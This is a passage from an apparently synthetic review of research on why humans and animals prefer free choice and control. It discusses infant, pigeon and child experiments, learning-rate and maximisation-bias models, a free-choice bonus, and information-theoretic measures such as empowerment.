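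The simulations show that selection can favour rewards for things that contribute to fitness only indirectly. This supports the part of the evolutionary argument about animals having too little time to learn. The simulations don't show that selection favours a reward for control, because none of the reward functions could take into account how many options a creature had or how much influence it had over events. The closest was the reward for a half-open box, but it depended on the state of the box. Because only the creature could open boxes, the simulation could not distinguish liking open boxes from liking to open them. If the wind sometimes opened boxes too, only a creature that liked open boxes would find those ones rewarding.

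The researchers also chose worlds in which opening boxes and searching corridors led to food, and they found the best reward functions by systematic search. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* describes a 2024 simulation that is closer to natural selection. Agents inherit a reward function from a parent, and births and deaths depend on each agent's age and energy. A similar simulation in which reward functions could include the number of available actions would test the argument more directly.

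The thirst result also suggests that a built-in reward for control should be modest, since one that was too strong would distract an animal from food. That fits the small preferences for free choice in pigeons, and the 4% to 5% that adults would pay to pick between lotteries they liked equally.

### Infants who gain and lose control

Young babies have had little time to learn that control is useful, so if they like it, that would be evidence that the liking is innate. In 1972 John Watson and Craig Ramey gave eight-week-old babies a pillow that made a mobile turn when they pressed it with their heads. Over two weeks, these babies pressed more and more, while babies whose mobiles turned on their own did not. Mothers of the babies with the working pillow reported that their babies smiled and cooed a lot.

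Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990) attached a string to the arms of infants aged two to eight months, so that pulling it brought up a picture and music. The infants showed more anger when the string stopped working. Leotti and colleagues cite a later experiment in which four-month-olds also became upset when the rewards kept coming but no longer depended on what they did, so missing the picture may not fully explain the anger. They infer that the desire for control may be present at birth.

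That conclusion is too strong, because a four-month-old has already learned a lot. A baby who feeds eight times a day has fed nearly a thousand times by then, often after crying to be fed. An ordinary prediction error could also explain the distress. If an infant has learned that pulling brings a picture, each pull that doesn't is a disappointment, even if a picture appears at another time. The mobile experiment is harder to explain this way, because the babies seemed to enjoy making the mobile turn more than watching it turn by itself. But it doesn't show that babies prefer free choices, because they had only one pillow and one thing to do with it.

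Leotti and colleagues also point to the harm animals suffer when they lose control. Rats become severely stressed when researchers restrain them, and zoo animals pace less and have lower stress hormone levels when they can enter another part of their enclosure. But restraint also stops a rat from moving, and a second area gives a zoo animal more space and more to do. These findings show that animals do badly when they can't do certain things, which is different from wanting a choice that doesn't affect the reward.

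### Working for food that is also free

Animals sometimes work for food when the same food is freely available in a nearby dish, which researchers call contrafreeloading. Rats did this in Carder and Berkowitz's experiment when the work was light. One would expect this behavior if animals enjoy making things happen.

Working for food when free food is available may also be sensible foraging. In the wild, an easy source of food can run out at any time, and an animal that keeps checking other sources will know where to go when it does. Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus reviewed the evidence in 1997 and favoured an explanation based on gathering information. On this view, working for food is useful in the wild because it provides information, and animals continue to do it in the laboratory, where the free food never runs out.

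Habit and association can also keep an animal working. Andrews and Zentall (2018), in *To peck or not peck*, note that pigeons sometimes keep pecking a lit key even when pecking prevents them from getting food. These birds are hardly exercising control over their food, so how much an animal works is a poor measure of how much it wants control.

A fairer test offers two options that give the same food at the same rate, but makes the food depend on the animal's actions in only one. Andrews and Zentall describe several such experiments. Moore and Fantino (1975) let pigeons choose between food that required a peck after a varying wait and food that came after a similar wait whatever they did, and the pigeons had no preference. In a similar experiment with four quail, one preferred the food that required a peck and the other three had no consistent preference. This is some of the best evidence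 against a general drive for control in birds. It isn't conclusive, because Moore and Fantino's pigeons also pecked at a moderate rate when they didn't have to, and they may not have noticed that the pecks were unnecessary.

In their own experiment, Andrews and Zentall let 12 pigeons choose between getting food for pecking after a delay and getting it for not pecking for ten seconds. The researchers matched the delays trial by trial. Six birds preferred not to peck, six were indifferent and none preferred to peck. The experiment doesn't test a wish for control, because food depended on the bird's behaviour either way, but it does show that pigeons don't seek out activity for its own sake.

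### A preference shared by distant species

Rats, pigeons, hens, monkeys and people all show some preference for choice. Birds and mammals last had a common ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so if the preference is inherited, either that ancestor already had it or it evolved more than once. Control may be so widely useful that the preference evolved repeatedly. But all these animals also learn from reward in much the same way, so if having options usually leads to more reward, each animal could learn the preference during its own life.

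Comparing species with different diets would be more informative than simply testing more species. An animal that eats many kinds of food has more to gain from keeping its options open than a specialist such as a koala, which eats little except eucalyptus leaves. If the preference evolved, it should be stronger in generalists, even when the animals have grown up in captivity on the same simple feeding routine. If each animal instead learns the preference for itself, generalists and specialists raised this way should show it about equally.

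### Differences between cultures

In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) compared Anglo American and Asian American children in two studies. In one, children solved anagrams from a category they had picked, or one they were told an experimenter or their mother had picked. In the other, they played a mathematics game in which they or other children made minor choices, such as which picture to use for a spaceship. Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose for themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when people they trusted, such as their mothers or classmates, chose for them.

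Deci and Ryan argue that both groups were satisfying the same need for autonomy, and that a child who identifies closely with her family can feel autonomous when she carries out its decisions. They note that both groups were least motivated when strangers or people they did not trust imposed the choice. Leotti and colleagues also believe that the need is universal and that culture affects how people satisfy it. They distinguish wanting to have choices from wanting to make them. In a study of 823 people's views on healthcare, 95.6% said that having choices was extremely important, but only 30.3% said the same about making them.

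This defence weakens the link between the need for autonomy and the laboratory preference, because if letting one's mother choose can satisfy the need, people who have it won't necessarily take the free route. The learned view explains the difference more simply, since children whose relatives choose well for them learn to expect good results from other people's choices. The study didn't test either explanation directly, because it measured the children's motivation after someone had chosen and didn't have them pick between a free and a forced route.

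It is also uncertain how well the result would replicate, as no direct replication of the 1999 studies seems to have become well known. Researchers have had trouble reproducing another of Iyengar and Lepper's findings, from 2000, that shoppers were more likely to buy jam when choosing from 6 kinds than from 24. That is only weak evidence against the earlier studies, which tested a different claim.

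### Raising animals without useful choices

The most direct test would control what animals learn from birth. Researchers could raise three groups of chicks on the same diet. In the first group, free choices would lead to better food than forced ones. In the second, both would lead to the same food. The third would have only forced choices. The researchers would then test all the birds for many weeks, offering them a free and a forced route with new colours and identical food.

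| Early experience | If the preference is learned | If evolution set a high starting value | If evolution made choice a lasting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choices brought better food | Prefer free route, then fade | Prefer free route, then fade | Prefer free route throughout |
| Free and forced choices brought the same food | Indifferent | Indifferent | Prefer free route throughout |
| Only forced choices | Indifferent | Prefer free route, then fade | Prefer free route throughout |

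No one could remove every useful choice from an animal's life. A chick that walks towards warmth has already gained something by choosing where to go, and a defender of the learned view could say that it generalised from this. Severe deprivation might also harm a chick in ways unrelated to choice, and some innate abilities develop only with normal experience. Indifference to free choice in a bird raised with forced choices would therefore be weak evidence against an inherited preference. If birds still had a lasting preference for free choices that had never brought them more reward, that would be strong evidence against the learned view, though the preference could also be a by-product of how animals learn from reward.

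*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes what seem to be the closest experiments, which were done with young monkeys. Some monkeys could control when they received treats, while others received them regardless of what they did. The monkeys with control later coped more actively with stress, and those without it were more anxious and explored less in new situations. Early experience of control therefore has lasting effects, as the learned view would predict. But these effects were on fear and exploration. The experiments did not test whether the monkeys without control would still prefer a free choice to an equally rewarded forced one.

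## The view that it is a by-product of how rewards are learned

An animal that never benefited from having options could still come to prefer a free choice if the way it learned from rewards exaggerated the value of whatever it picked. On this view, the learning process was useful and the preference for choice was a side effect. Researchers have proposed three ways this could happen. People may learn more from the good outcomes of their own choices, they may overrate the best of several uncertain options, or choosing may add a little value to every reward. Each proposal has a formula, and the formulas make different predictions about when the preference should disappear.

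### Liking what one has picked

People value things more after picking them. Kool (2013) describes a study that Ellen Langer published in 1975, in which some people picked a lottery ticket and others were given one. Those who had picked were later less willing to trade their ticket, although both groups had the same chance of winning. This is chosen-item bias, which differs from preference for choice. Langer's participants wanted to keep a ticket they had picked, but that doesn't show they would have preferred picking a ticket to being given one.

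One old explanation is that choosing changes how much people like things. In 1956 Jack Brehm had people rate some items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate the items again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, giving up something they like makes people uncomfortable, and coming to like it less eases that discomfort.

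Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the ratings can move apart even if nobody's liking changes. Someone who gives two records 6 out of 10 may already like one slightly more. They will probably pick that one, and the second rating may reveal the difference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013). Participants picked one of two faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the picture they had rejected. Many didn't notice, and they later tended to favour the face they wrongly believed they had picked. An earlier liking can't explain this, because it would have favoured the other face.

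A change in liking after a choice could make a free route more attractive, but Munuera and colleagues point out that this change seems to occur only after choices between closely valued things. In the certain-reward block of their euro experiment, one free image always paid and the other never did. Choosing the image that paid left participants with no discomfort to resolve, yet they took the free route as often in that block as in the others.

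### Learning more from one's own good outcomes

Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, proposed a mechanism that doesn't involve discomfort. While modelling how the brain works out which action led to a reward, they realised that their model should overvalue things it had chosen. They then tested this prediction on people.

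Brown University, where the researchers worked, reports that 80 people played a game with Japanese characters. Each character had its own chance of winning or losing a point, with chances of winning from 20% to 80%. Participants learned about two sets of six characters. In one set they saw two characters at a time and picked one, and in the other the computer marked the one they had to take. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu explain in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* that the computer copied each person's free choices into the forced set, so ordinary learning should have given each free character and the matching forced one the same value. Participants then saw characters in pairs and picked the one they thought more likely to win.

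Participants tended to pick a free character over its equally rewarded forced counterpart. They did this for all three characters that won more often than they lost, but not for the three that lost more often. Niv and colleagues consider this better evidence than earlier studies of chosen items, where choices may only have revealed existing preferences.

The proposed mechanism is in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. One of them, the striatum, represents how much reward different actions bring. When a reward is better than expected, cells in a region called the SNc release dopamine into the striatum, which strengthens the connections that led to the action. The dopamine reaches many connections at once, so the brain needs some way to strengthen only the right ones. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that a neighbouring region, the SNr, solves this problem.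 The SNr normally holds back both actions and the dopamine cells. When the striatum's signals for one action are strong enough, the SNr stops holding back that action and the dopamine cells, so an unexpected reward has a larger effect. According to Frank's *Interactive dynamics of corticostriatal function*, a mechanism of this kind substantially improves learning in complex tasks. The mechanism would therefore be useful whether or not a preference for choice has any benefit of its own.

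Cockburn and colleagues compared participants with different versions of DARPP-32, a gene that affects how striatal cells respond to dopamine, but didn't measure dopamine itself. Participants whose version made them responsive to large rewards had the strongest bias for characters that won 80% of the time, and the bias shrank as the chance of winning fell. The others had the strongest bias at 60%. The model reproduced both patterns when the researchers changed its balance between learning from good outcomes and learning from bad ones. This links the bias to learning in the striatum, but Niv and colleagues note that the two groups probably didn't differ in the extra learning after free choices, so comparing them can't show what causes that extra learning. The result also needs replication, because many links between single genes and behaviour found in samples of this size have not been replicated.

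The extra learning has a simple formula. With the learning rule from earlier, let a1 be the learning rate when an outcome is better than expected and a2 the rate when it is worse:

V becomes V + a1(r − V) after a good surprise  
V becomes V + a2(r − V) after a bad surprise

Suppose the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In an average trial, good surprises push V up by p × a1 × (1 − V) and bad ones push it down by (1 − p) × a2 × V. V stops drifting when the two are equal, which gives:

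settled value = a1·p / (a1·p + a2·(1 − p))

If the rates are equal, the settled value is p, the true average. If a1 is twice a2, it is higher:

| Chance of reward | Settled value, equal rates | Settled value, a1 twice a2 | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.107 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inflation vanishes when the reward is certain because there are no bad surprises to underweight. In the model, it ends up larger for a character that wins 20% of the time than for one that wins 80%, but Cockburn and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. This may be partly because participants rarely picked the poorer character of a pair, so its value had little time to inflate. With a starting value of 0.5 and learning rates of 0.2 for good surprises after a free choice and 0.1 for all other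 surprises, six picks of a 20% character would put the free version ahead by only about 0.05. The circuit might also amplify good surprises less when the striatum's signal for an action is weak.

Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found unequal learning rates more directly, in four experiments with about a hundred people who gained or lost money. According to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, participants gave more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones after free choices, but weighted both equally after forced choices. In two experiments in *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, rewards similarly influenced the next choice of task more if participants had picked the rewarded task themselves.

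Some of this may be habit. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* examines how to distinguish unequal learning from perseverance, the tendency to repeat earlier choices. Someone who repeats a choice out of habit after a loss can look like someone who learns little from losses. Forced trials involve no choice to repeat, so this habit would also appear only after free choices. It might explain why Cockburn's participants had a bias only for rewarding characters, since they had picked those most often.

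Niv and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention when they have to earn a reward by choosing well than when they are following instructions. But if attention strengthens learning from good and bad outcomes equally, values still settle at p, with no lasting inflation. Attention would matter only while values are still changing, when it would make the values of good items rise faster and those of poor items fall faster. Starting from 0.5, the value of an 80% character reaches 0.76 after 20 trials at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 0.69 at 0.05. The value of a 20% character falls to 0.24 at the faster rate and 0.31 at the slower one. Attentive choosers would therefore prefer the free version of a good character and the forced version of a poor one. Cockburn's participants had no bias either way among the poor characters, so attention would have to strengthen the effect of good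 outcomes in particular. Giersiepen, in a doctoral dissertation, found that free choice at first boosted the brain's response to good and bad feedback alike, and that differences between the two appeared later.

An animal experiment did not find a related effect. *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues* compared animals that could control events with animals that could not, and simulated the animals with control as learning more strongly from good surprises. The simulation predicted that they would still respond more than the others once learning had levelled off. They didn't, though they may have been responding at close to the highest rate that the experiment could measure.

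Calling unequal learning a by-product assumes that it is good for something else, and the evidence on that is mixed. In simulations by Chambon and colleagues, artificial learners with this bias did best at the same tasks, and their results varied less. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports that people learn more from good surprises than bad ones about the option they picked, and the reverse for the option they passed up. Participants with the largest bias did worse when the odds reversed. The bias may therefore help learners in a stable world but hurt them in a changing one.

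### How a liked item becomes a liked choice

Cockburn's participants picked between characters, never between having a choice and not having one, so the experiment shows a bias toward chosen items but not a preference for choice. That bias can explain the preference only if the inflated value of the chosen items passes back to whatever leads to them.

The learning rule allows this because the coloured square that leads to a choice takes on the value of the images that follow. Suppose every image in the euro experiment pays half the time, but the free images have an inflated value of 0.667 and the forced image has a value of 0.5. Both squares start at 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.2, the free square rises to 0.533 after one visit and 0.56 after two, and gradually approaches 0.667. The forced square stays at 0.5. The participant now prefers the free square, although both squares have led to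 equal rewards.

This explanation works only if the learner values each square by what it has learned about the images. A learner that kept a plain average of the rewards that followed each square, or worked out the odds afresh each time, would find the squares equal and have no preference, even if it strongly favoured the images it had picked. The bias towards chosen images would also fail to produce a preference for choice if the experimenter kept replacing the images, unless the learner had generalised from other choices. A direct test would measure the bias and the preference in the same people. If the bias causes the preference, people with a larger bias should take the free route more often.

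### Overrating the best of several guesses

A learner can overvalue a free choice even if it learns from free and forced outcomes in exactly the same way. Many models of learning, including the widely used Q-learning algorithm, value a set of options by the learner's highest estimate for any of them. If two images each give a reward half the time, after a few trials one will usually have given more rewards by luck, and the learner uses that image's estimate as the value of the pair. The forced route leads to only one image, whose estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The free choice therefore tends to seem more valuable, an error called maximisation bias. Similarly, the company that wins an auction for an oilfield is often the one that most overestimated how much oil it contained.

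If two options are equally good, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s, the larger estimate is too high on average by:

bias = s / √π ≈ 0.56·s

For an option that pays with probability p, the error after n trials is s = √(p(1 − p)/n). At even odds, 25 trials per option give an s of 0.1 and a bias of about 0.056, and 100 trials per option reduce the bias to 0.028. Like this bias, option value is the average of a maximum minus the maximum of two averages. With the snacks, the difference was a real gain because the eater knew on the day which snack was better. Here the difference comes only from estimation errors, so the learner expects a gain it does not get.

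The bias grows with the number of options, from about 0.85·s for three equally good options to 1.16·s for five. This fits the macaques that favoured routes with more of the better alternatives, but not the pigeons, whose preference did not reliably grow with the number of keys. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with children's preference for bigger plates of identical sweets. A child who knows that the sweets are the same needs only one estimate for all of them, so picking the highest estimate adds no bias, however many sweets are on the plate.

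If the learner averages over all its trials, maximisation bias should shrink with experience. A learner with a fixed learning rate gives recent outcomes more weight, so its estimates keep fluctuating. At a rate of 0.1 and even odds of reward, the error in each estimate levels off at about 0.115, which gives a bias of 0.065 however long the experiment lasts, provided the learner keeps sampling both options. If it mostly picks the option it rates higher, most of the bias disappears, because new outcomes correct an overestimate of that option, while an underestimate of the other option, which it rarely tries, goes uncorrected.

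The euro experiment gives little support to this explanation. In the low block, where both free images paid half the time, the preference should have been strongest at the start of the test, when estimates were roughest, but it started lower than in the other blocks and rose. In the medium block, the free images paid 75% and 25% of the time. After 25 trials with each, the poorer image would almost never have the higher estimate, and the bias would be under 0.001, yet participants still took the free route 62% of the time. In the certain block, the learner has no errors to make, and Munuera and colleagues conclude that Q-learning alone can't produce the preference they observed there.

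Niv and colleagues considered a related explanation for chosen-item bias. If the value of an item fluctuates at random, people will tend to pick it when its value happens to be high, and this could strengthen what they learn from the outcome. The effect should be largest for poor items, because people pick those only when their value is unusually high. However, Cockburn and colleagues found the bias only among good items.

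### A bonus for choosing

Munuera and colleagues added the extra value directly. In their free-choice bonus, the learner treats every outcome on the free route as if it were larger by a fixed amount b:

prediction error = (r + b) − V

The bonus raises the value of the free images, and that increase passes back to the free square. If the learner gives the square the value of its better image, the free square's value settles at b above that of an equally good forced square, whatever the odds of reward.

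They fitted 48 models to each participant's choices. The models differed in whether they included the bonus, whether they included a tendency to repeat the previous first-stage pick, and whether the two stages had separate learning rates and separate levels of randomness. They also differed in how value passed back from the images to the square. Some models used the best image or the image the learner picked next. Others used a weighted mixture of the best and worst images:

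value of free square = w × best + (1 − w) × worst

The method for comparing models penalised extra terms, so a model with a bonus had to fit clearly better to win. Of the 41 participants who took the free route more than half the time, the best model for 33 included the bonus. The bonus and the weight w also explain why some people avoid free choices that include a bad option. With a bonus of 0.13, which is about what the indifference point in the follow-up experiment implies, the free square would be worth more or less than the forced one by these amounts:

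| Weight on the best image | Low block | Medium block | Certain block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 0.9 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.13 | +0.03 | −0.07 |

A person with a weight of 0.8 would favour the free route when both images are equally good, but avoid it when one of them never gives a reward, even if they never picked that image. Models that gave some weight to the worst image fitted 16 of the 58 participants best, and for 14 of those 16 the model also needed the bonus.

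The average preference was almost the same in the three blocks, but as the best image became more reliable, those 16 participants took the free route less often and the others took it more often. The researchers sorted participants using models fitted to the same choices, which would produce some of this contrast by itself. Still, most participants liked the free route at least as much when its best reward was certain as when it was not, although unequal learning rates and maximisation bias predict no preference when the reward is certain.

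### Where each mechanism predicts indifference

The table compares how much extra value each mechanism would give the free square in the euro experiment, for a learner that values a pair by its better image.

| | Low block | Medium block | Certain block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal learning rates, a1 twice a2 | 0.167 | 0.107 | 0 |
| Maximisation bias, 25 trials per image | 0.056 | under 0.001 | 0 |
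| Free-choice bonus of 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Free route picked | 65% | 62% | 66% |

Under the choice rule described earlier, if an extra 0.167 in learned value produces the 65% preference in the low block, unequal learning rates predict about 60% in the medium block and 50% in the certain block. A slow learner might still have a small preference in the certain block because its values have not yet settled. With learning rates of 0.2 for free images and 0.1 for forced ones, and both values starting from 0, 24 practice trials on each route would bring the free image to 0.995 and the forced one to 0.92. But after another 16 forced trials, the forced image would reach 0.985 and the preference would almost disappear, whereas the participants' preference stayed level.

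Participants' estimates of how often the images paid also count against unequal learning rates. In the follow-up experiment, the better free image paid 75% of the time, and participants estimated about 72% on average. Unequal learning should have raised their estimate to the 0.857 in the formula. People's feelings about an image may not affect their estimate of its odds, though Cockburn's participants did favour chosen characters when asked which was more likely to win.

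In many of the other experiments, the reward was certain too. The pigeons in the yellow-key experiment always got food from the green key after 20 seconds, and the children in Ackerlund Brandt's first study got a sweet every time they touched either of the stacks that led to food. Unequal learning rates should produce no lasting preference when the reward is certain, yet most of the birds and 20 of the 30 children had one. The preference should be strongest at even odds, but only three of 11 pigeons preferred the free route when each key gave food half the time. Karsina's 11 students also won about half the time, and seven of them did not prefer to select their own numbers before training, though selecting took more work.

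If the preference comes from a free-choice bonus, or from unequal learning rates and uncertain rewards, it should grow as a learner gains experience of free and forced choices. If it comes from maximisation bias, it should not grow once the learner has tried each option a few times. If it was learned from choices that were rewarded, it should fade when the rewards are equal. The preference did grow in some studies. Perdue's monkeys preferred free choice only after hundreds of blocks, four of Ackerlund Brandt's children came to prefer it after trying both stacks, and students who had opened boxes wanted to pick more often than people who had only heard about the task. But in each case, the subjects may just have needed time to learn what the icons, stacks or boxes meant.

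The by-product view has more trouble explaining one-off decisions. People who paid to pick between two lotteries had no earlier outcomes with those lotteries to exaggerate. They might instead have learned to overvalue choosing in ordinary life and carried that over to the lotteries. The by-product view would then differ from the learned view only in where the value of choosing came from. In the learned view, people's past choices really brought them more, while in the by-product view people only learned as if they had.

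### Whether the bonus explains anything

The free-choice bonus fits the certain block best, but it is also the most open to the objection that it only restates the finding. People act as if choosing were worth something, and the model adds a bonus to the value of choosing without explaining why the bonus exists. The bonus is also the same quantity as the lasting reward that evolution might have attached to free choice, so a good fit can't show that the preference is a by-product. Munuera and colleagues themselves suggest an evolutionary origin.

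The preference could instead be a simple lean towards the free square, as some people favour the left-hand door, without any value placed on what follows it. Munuera and colleagues tested a lean of this kind, and the bonus fitted better. Because the bonus also changes the value of the images, it predicts that people will prefer an image they picked freely to an equally good one they had to take. Cockburn and colleagues observed this chosen-item bias in a different task. The bonus would therefore account for both findings, while a lean towards the free square would account only for the first.

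This may be the wrong way to connect them, though. A fixed bonus applies to every outcome, so a freely chosen character that usually loses should also gain, but Cockburn's participants had no bias for such characters. A bonus that came only with wins would fit better. If each win on the free route counted for 17% more than one on the forced route, a character that wins 20% of the time would gain 0.03 and one that wins 80% of the time would gain 0.14. In the euro experiment, the free square would gain 0.085 in the low block, 0.13 in the medium block and 0.17 in the certain block, and most participants did favour the free route more as its best reward became more reliable. A bonus for wins would not explain why some of Cockburn's participants had the strongest bias for characters that won 60% of the time.

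Munuera and colleagues warn that a bonus and unequal learning rates are hard to tell apart, because Chambon and colleagues found that a model with altered outcomes could reproduce the results of one with unequal rates. Testing routes that are always or never rewarded would distinguish them. When every outcome is a win, unequal rates predict indifference once learning has finished, while a fixed bonus and a bonus tied to wins both predict a preference. When no outcome is a win, only a fixed bonus predicts a preference. The closest existing evidence is an experiment by Shoval and colleagues in which it made no difference which number a box contained. Only about half of the students wanted to pick for themselves, which weakly favours a bonus tied to wins.

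## Whether options or control are preferred

A free choice usually offers more options, more influence over what happens and the chance to decide for oneself, but these don't always go together. A vending machine with ten buttons that all deliver the same cola offers many options but no influence over which drink comes out. A light switch has only two positions, but the person using it controls whether the room is dark. Someone who picks their own lottery numbers makes a decision without changing the odds of winning.

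The explanations differ in whether they best predict a preference for more options, for affecting the outcome, or for deciding itself. If people learned to like choosing because their choices were rewarded, they should like large selections, which in everyday life are more likely to include something they want. Maximisation bias grows with the number of options, so it also predicts a preference for large selections. An evolved drive for control predicts that people like to affect the outcome, so ten buttons that all give the same cola should be no more attractive than one. A free-choice bonus applies to anything the subject picked, so it predicts that subjects like deciding even when the decision changes nothing. These links are loose, because a lifetime of rewarded choices could teach someone to like all three.

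### Measuring how much difference a choice makes

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, put a number on the difference that a choice makes. Instrumental divergence is how far apart the outcome distributions of the available actions are. The measure comes from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. With H for uncertainty:

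instrumental divergence = H(outcome if each action is equally likely) − average H(outcome of each action)

Suppose one button plays a high note 90% of the time and a low note 10% of the time, and another button does the reverse. A listener who doesn't know which button the player pressed has one bit of uncertainty, because both notes are equally likely. A listener who knows the button has −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or 0.47 bits. The instrumental divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both buttons play the high note 90% of the time, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits whether or not the listener knows the button, so the divergence is 0.

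A related measure, empowerment, is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about what follows. The agent reaches this maximum by dividing its actions among the options in the best way. For the two buttons above, that means pressing each half the time, so empowerment is also 0.53 bits. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) traces the measure to Daniel Polani and colleagues, who were trying to specify how intelligence might emerge in very simple organisms.

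The two measures differ when some options are duplicates. If two buttons always play the high note and one always plays the low note, the divergence is 0.92 bits, because the formula gives every button equal weight. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can press the low button half the time. Extra copies of a button add nothing to empowerment, which is 4 bits for sixteen buttons that play different notes and 0 for sixteen that play the same note.

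Neither measure depends on whether the agent wants any of the outcomes, but control is useful when wants change. In an example from Mistry and Liljeholm, one action mostly brings food and another mostly brings water, so a person can get whichever they need at the moment. If both actions brought the same mixture, neither would be better for a thirsty or hungry person, and the option value would be zero. Because a choice can have option value only if its actions lead to different outcomes, it is hard to test whether people value control for itself.

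### More of the same sweet

Tiger, Hanley and Hernandez (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Value of Choice with Preschool Children*, found that preschoolers picked the route that offered a choice more often as the number of identical sweets on the plate grew, although choosing among identical sweets gives a child no control by either measure, however many there are.

Ackerlund Brandt suggests that offering more items may teach children to like choice. If so, it is unclear how, because the larger plates never gave the children more to eat. Practice could have contributed, since the number of sweets offered grew as the children gained experience.

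The fuller plate itself may also have attracted the children. For three of them, the choice plate grew from 5 sweets to 10 and then 15, while the forced route still had one. A better test would put 15 sweets on each plate in Schmidt and colleagues' comparison of equal plates.

When Penman offered more identical sweets, only one child picked the choice route more often. Pigeons' preference for choice doesn't reliably grow with the number of keys either. The evidence for a preference for more options in themselves therefore comes mostly from the six children in Tiger's study.

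### Rooms that differ in control

Mistry and Liljeholm kept the number of options equal and varied how much the choice between them affected the outcome. They asked 24 undergraduates to imagine gambling in a casino with four slot machines. Two gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time. The other two had the same odds but gave blue tokens instead of green. The students first practised on each machine until they could estimate its odds closely.

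At the start of each of 36 blocks, the students picked one of two rooms, each with two machines, and then played six times in that room. The instrumental divergence was 0.7 bits in a mixed room, which had one machine of each kind, and 0 in a matched room, which had two of the same kind. Students made their own choices in both rooms, so a preference for choosing could not lead them to favour either room.

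In 12 of the blocks, every machine paid $1.70 per play on average, and the students chose between a mixed and a matched room. They preferred the mixed room, and their average share of mixed picks was about one standard deviation above 50%, a large effect. The money was imaginary, though, and the students took part for course credit.

A mixed room also offered three colours of token instead of two, so the students may have liked the variety. In a second experiment, another 24 undergraduates chose between playing in one room themselves and letting a computer play in the other. The computer alternated between the machines, so a mixed room still gave all three colours. Students favoured mixed rooms more when they would play themselves. They were indifferent when the computer would play in the mixed room and they would play in the matched one. They also preferred playing to watching more strongly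 when both rooms were mixed than when both were matched.

These results suggest that people like deciding more when it makes a difference. But control was also useful in this game, because the tokens' values changed about every fourth block, always after the students had committed to a room. For example, when a green token was worth $2, a blue one $1 and a red one $3, a green machine paid $2.30 per play and a blue one $1.60. A student in a mixed room could switch to the green machine, while a student in a matched room might be stuck with two blue ones. A matched room was equally likely to end up with the better or the worse machines, so its expected payment after a change was $1.95 per play, against $2.30 for a mixed room. With a one-in-four chance of a change, the mixed room was worth about 9 cents more per play.

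That advantage is small, and students earned almost the same in both rooms over the 12 blocks, $10.84 and $10.72 per block. But they may have learned during the game that mixed rooms were safer. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker or absent if the values had stayed the same.

They also argue that students gave up money for control, based on blocks where the rooms differed in average payment. Students strongly preferred the mixed room when the matched room paid $1.60 per play, but had no significant preference when it paid $2.30. The researchers valued the mixed room at $1.95, the average of its two machines, and inferred that the appeal of control had made up for the lower payment. But a student who always played the better machine in the mixed room would also get $2.30 per play, so someone who cared only about money would also prefer the mixed room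 in the first case and have no preference in the second.

### Machines for work and machines for play

Yiu and colleagues tested whether people's liking for control depends on having a use for it. They showed three machines to 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Each machine turned one star into another and had a big, a medium and a small slot. One machine produced the same size of star from every slot. In another, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. The third produced sizes at random.

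The machine whose slots set the size gives log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, of empowerment. The other two give 0 because people can't control what they make, whether the machine always produces the same star or varies its output at random. After several tasks, such as making hats of particular sizes, participants said which machine they would keep to "work to make new things" and which they would keep if they could have more things to play with.

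| Machine | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size every time | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Slot sets the size | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Random size | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

Yiu and colleagues report some of these shares directly, and the rest follow from their test statistics. (They print 66.7% where the table has 7%, evidently a slip for 6.7%.)

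Children preferred the controllable machine for work but were evenly split for play. Adults preferred it for both, though less strongly for play. Both groups favored the random machine more for play than for work. The play question is a better test of whether people value control for itself, because a preference for control in work may only show that it helps people make particular things. The adults' preference for control in play may still reflect the tasks they had just done, for which the controllable machine was usually the best tool.

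Participants' preferences also depended on which kind of control they needed. In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used one machine that let them control the size of the stars and another that let them control the brightness. To make bigger things, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults would keep the size machine. To make brighter things, 71% and 88% would keep the brightness machine.

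Babies may provide better evidence that control is attractive without a goal. Yiu and colleagues describe studies from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies in such experiments kept kicking even when they only glanced at the mobile, so the sight of it moving can't have been the main attraction. In a 2023 study, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which made the mobile move less but showed more clearly what their kicks did. A baby with one ribbon doesn't have several options to choose from, so babies seem to like having an effect. But kicking may also be pleasant exercise, or a habit that persists after the baby loses interest in the mobile.

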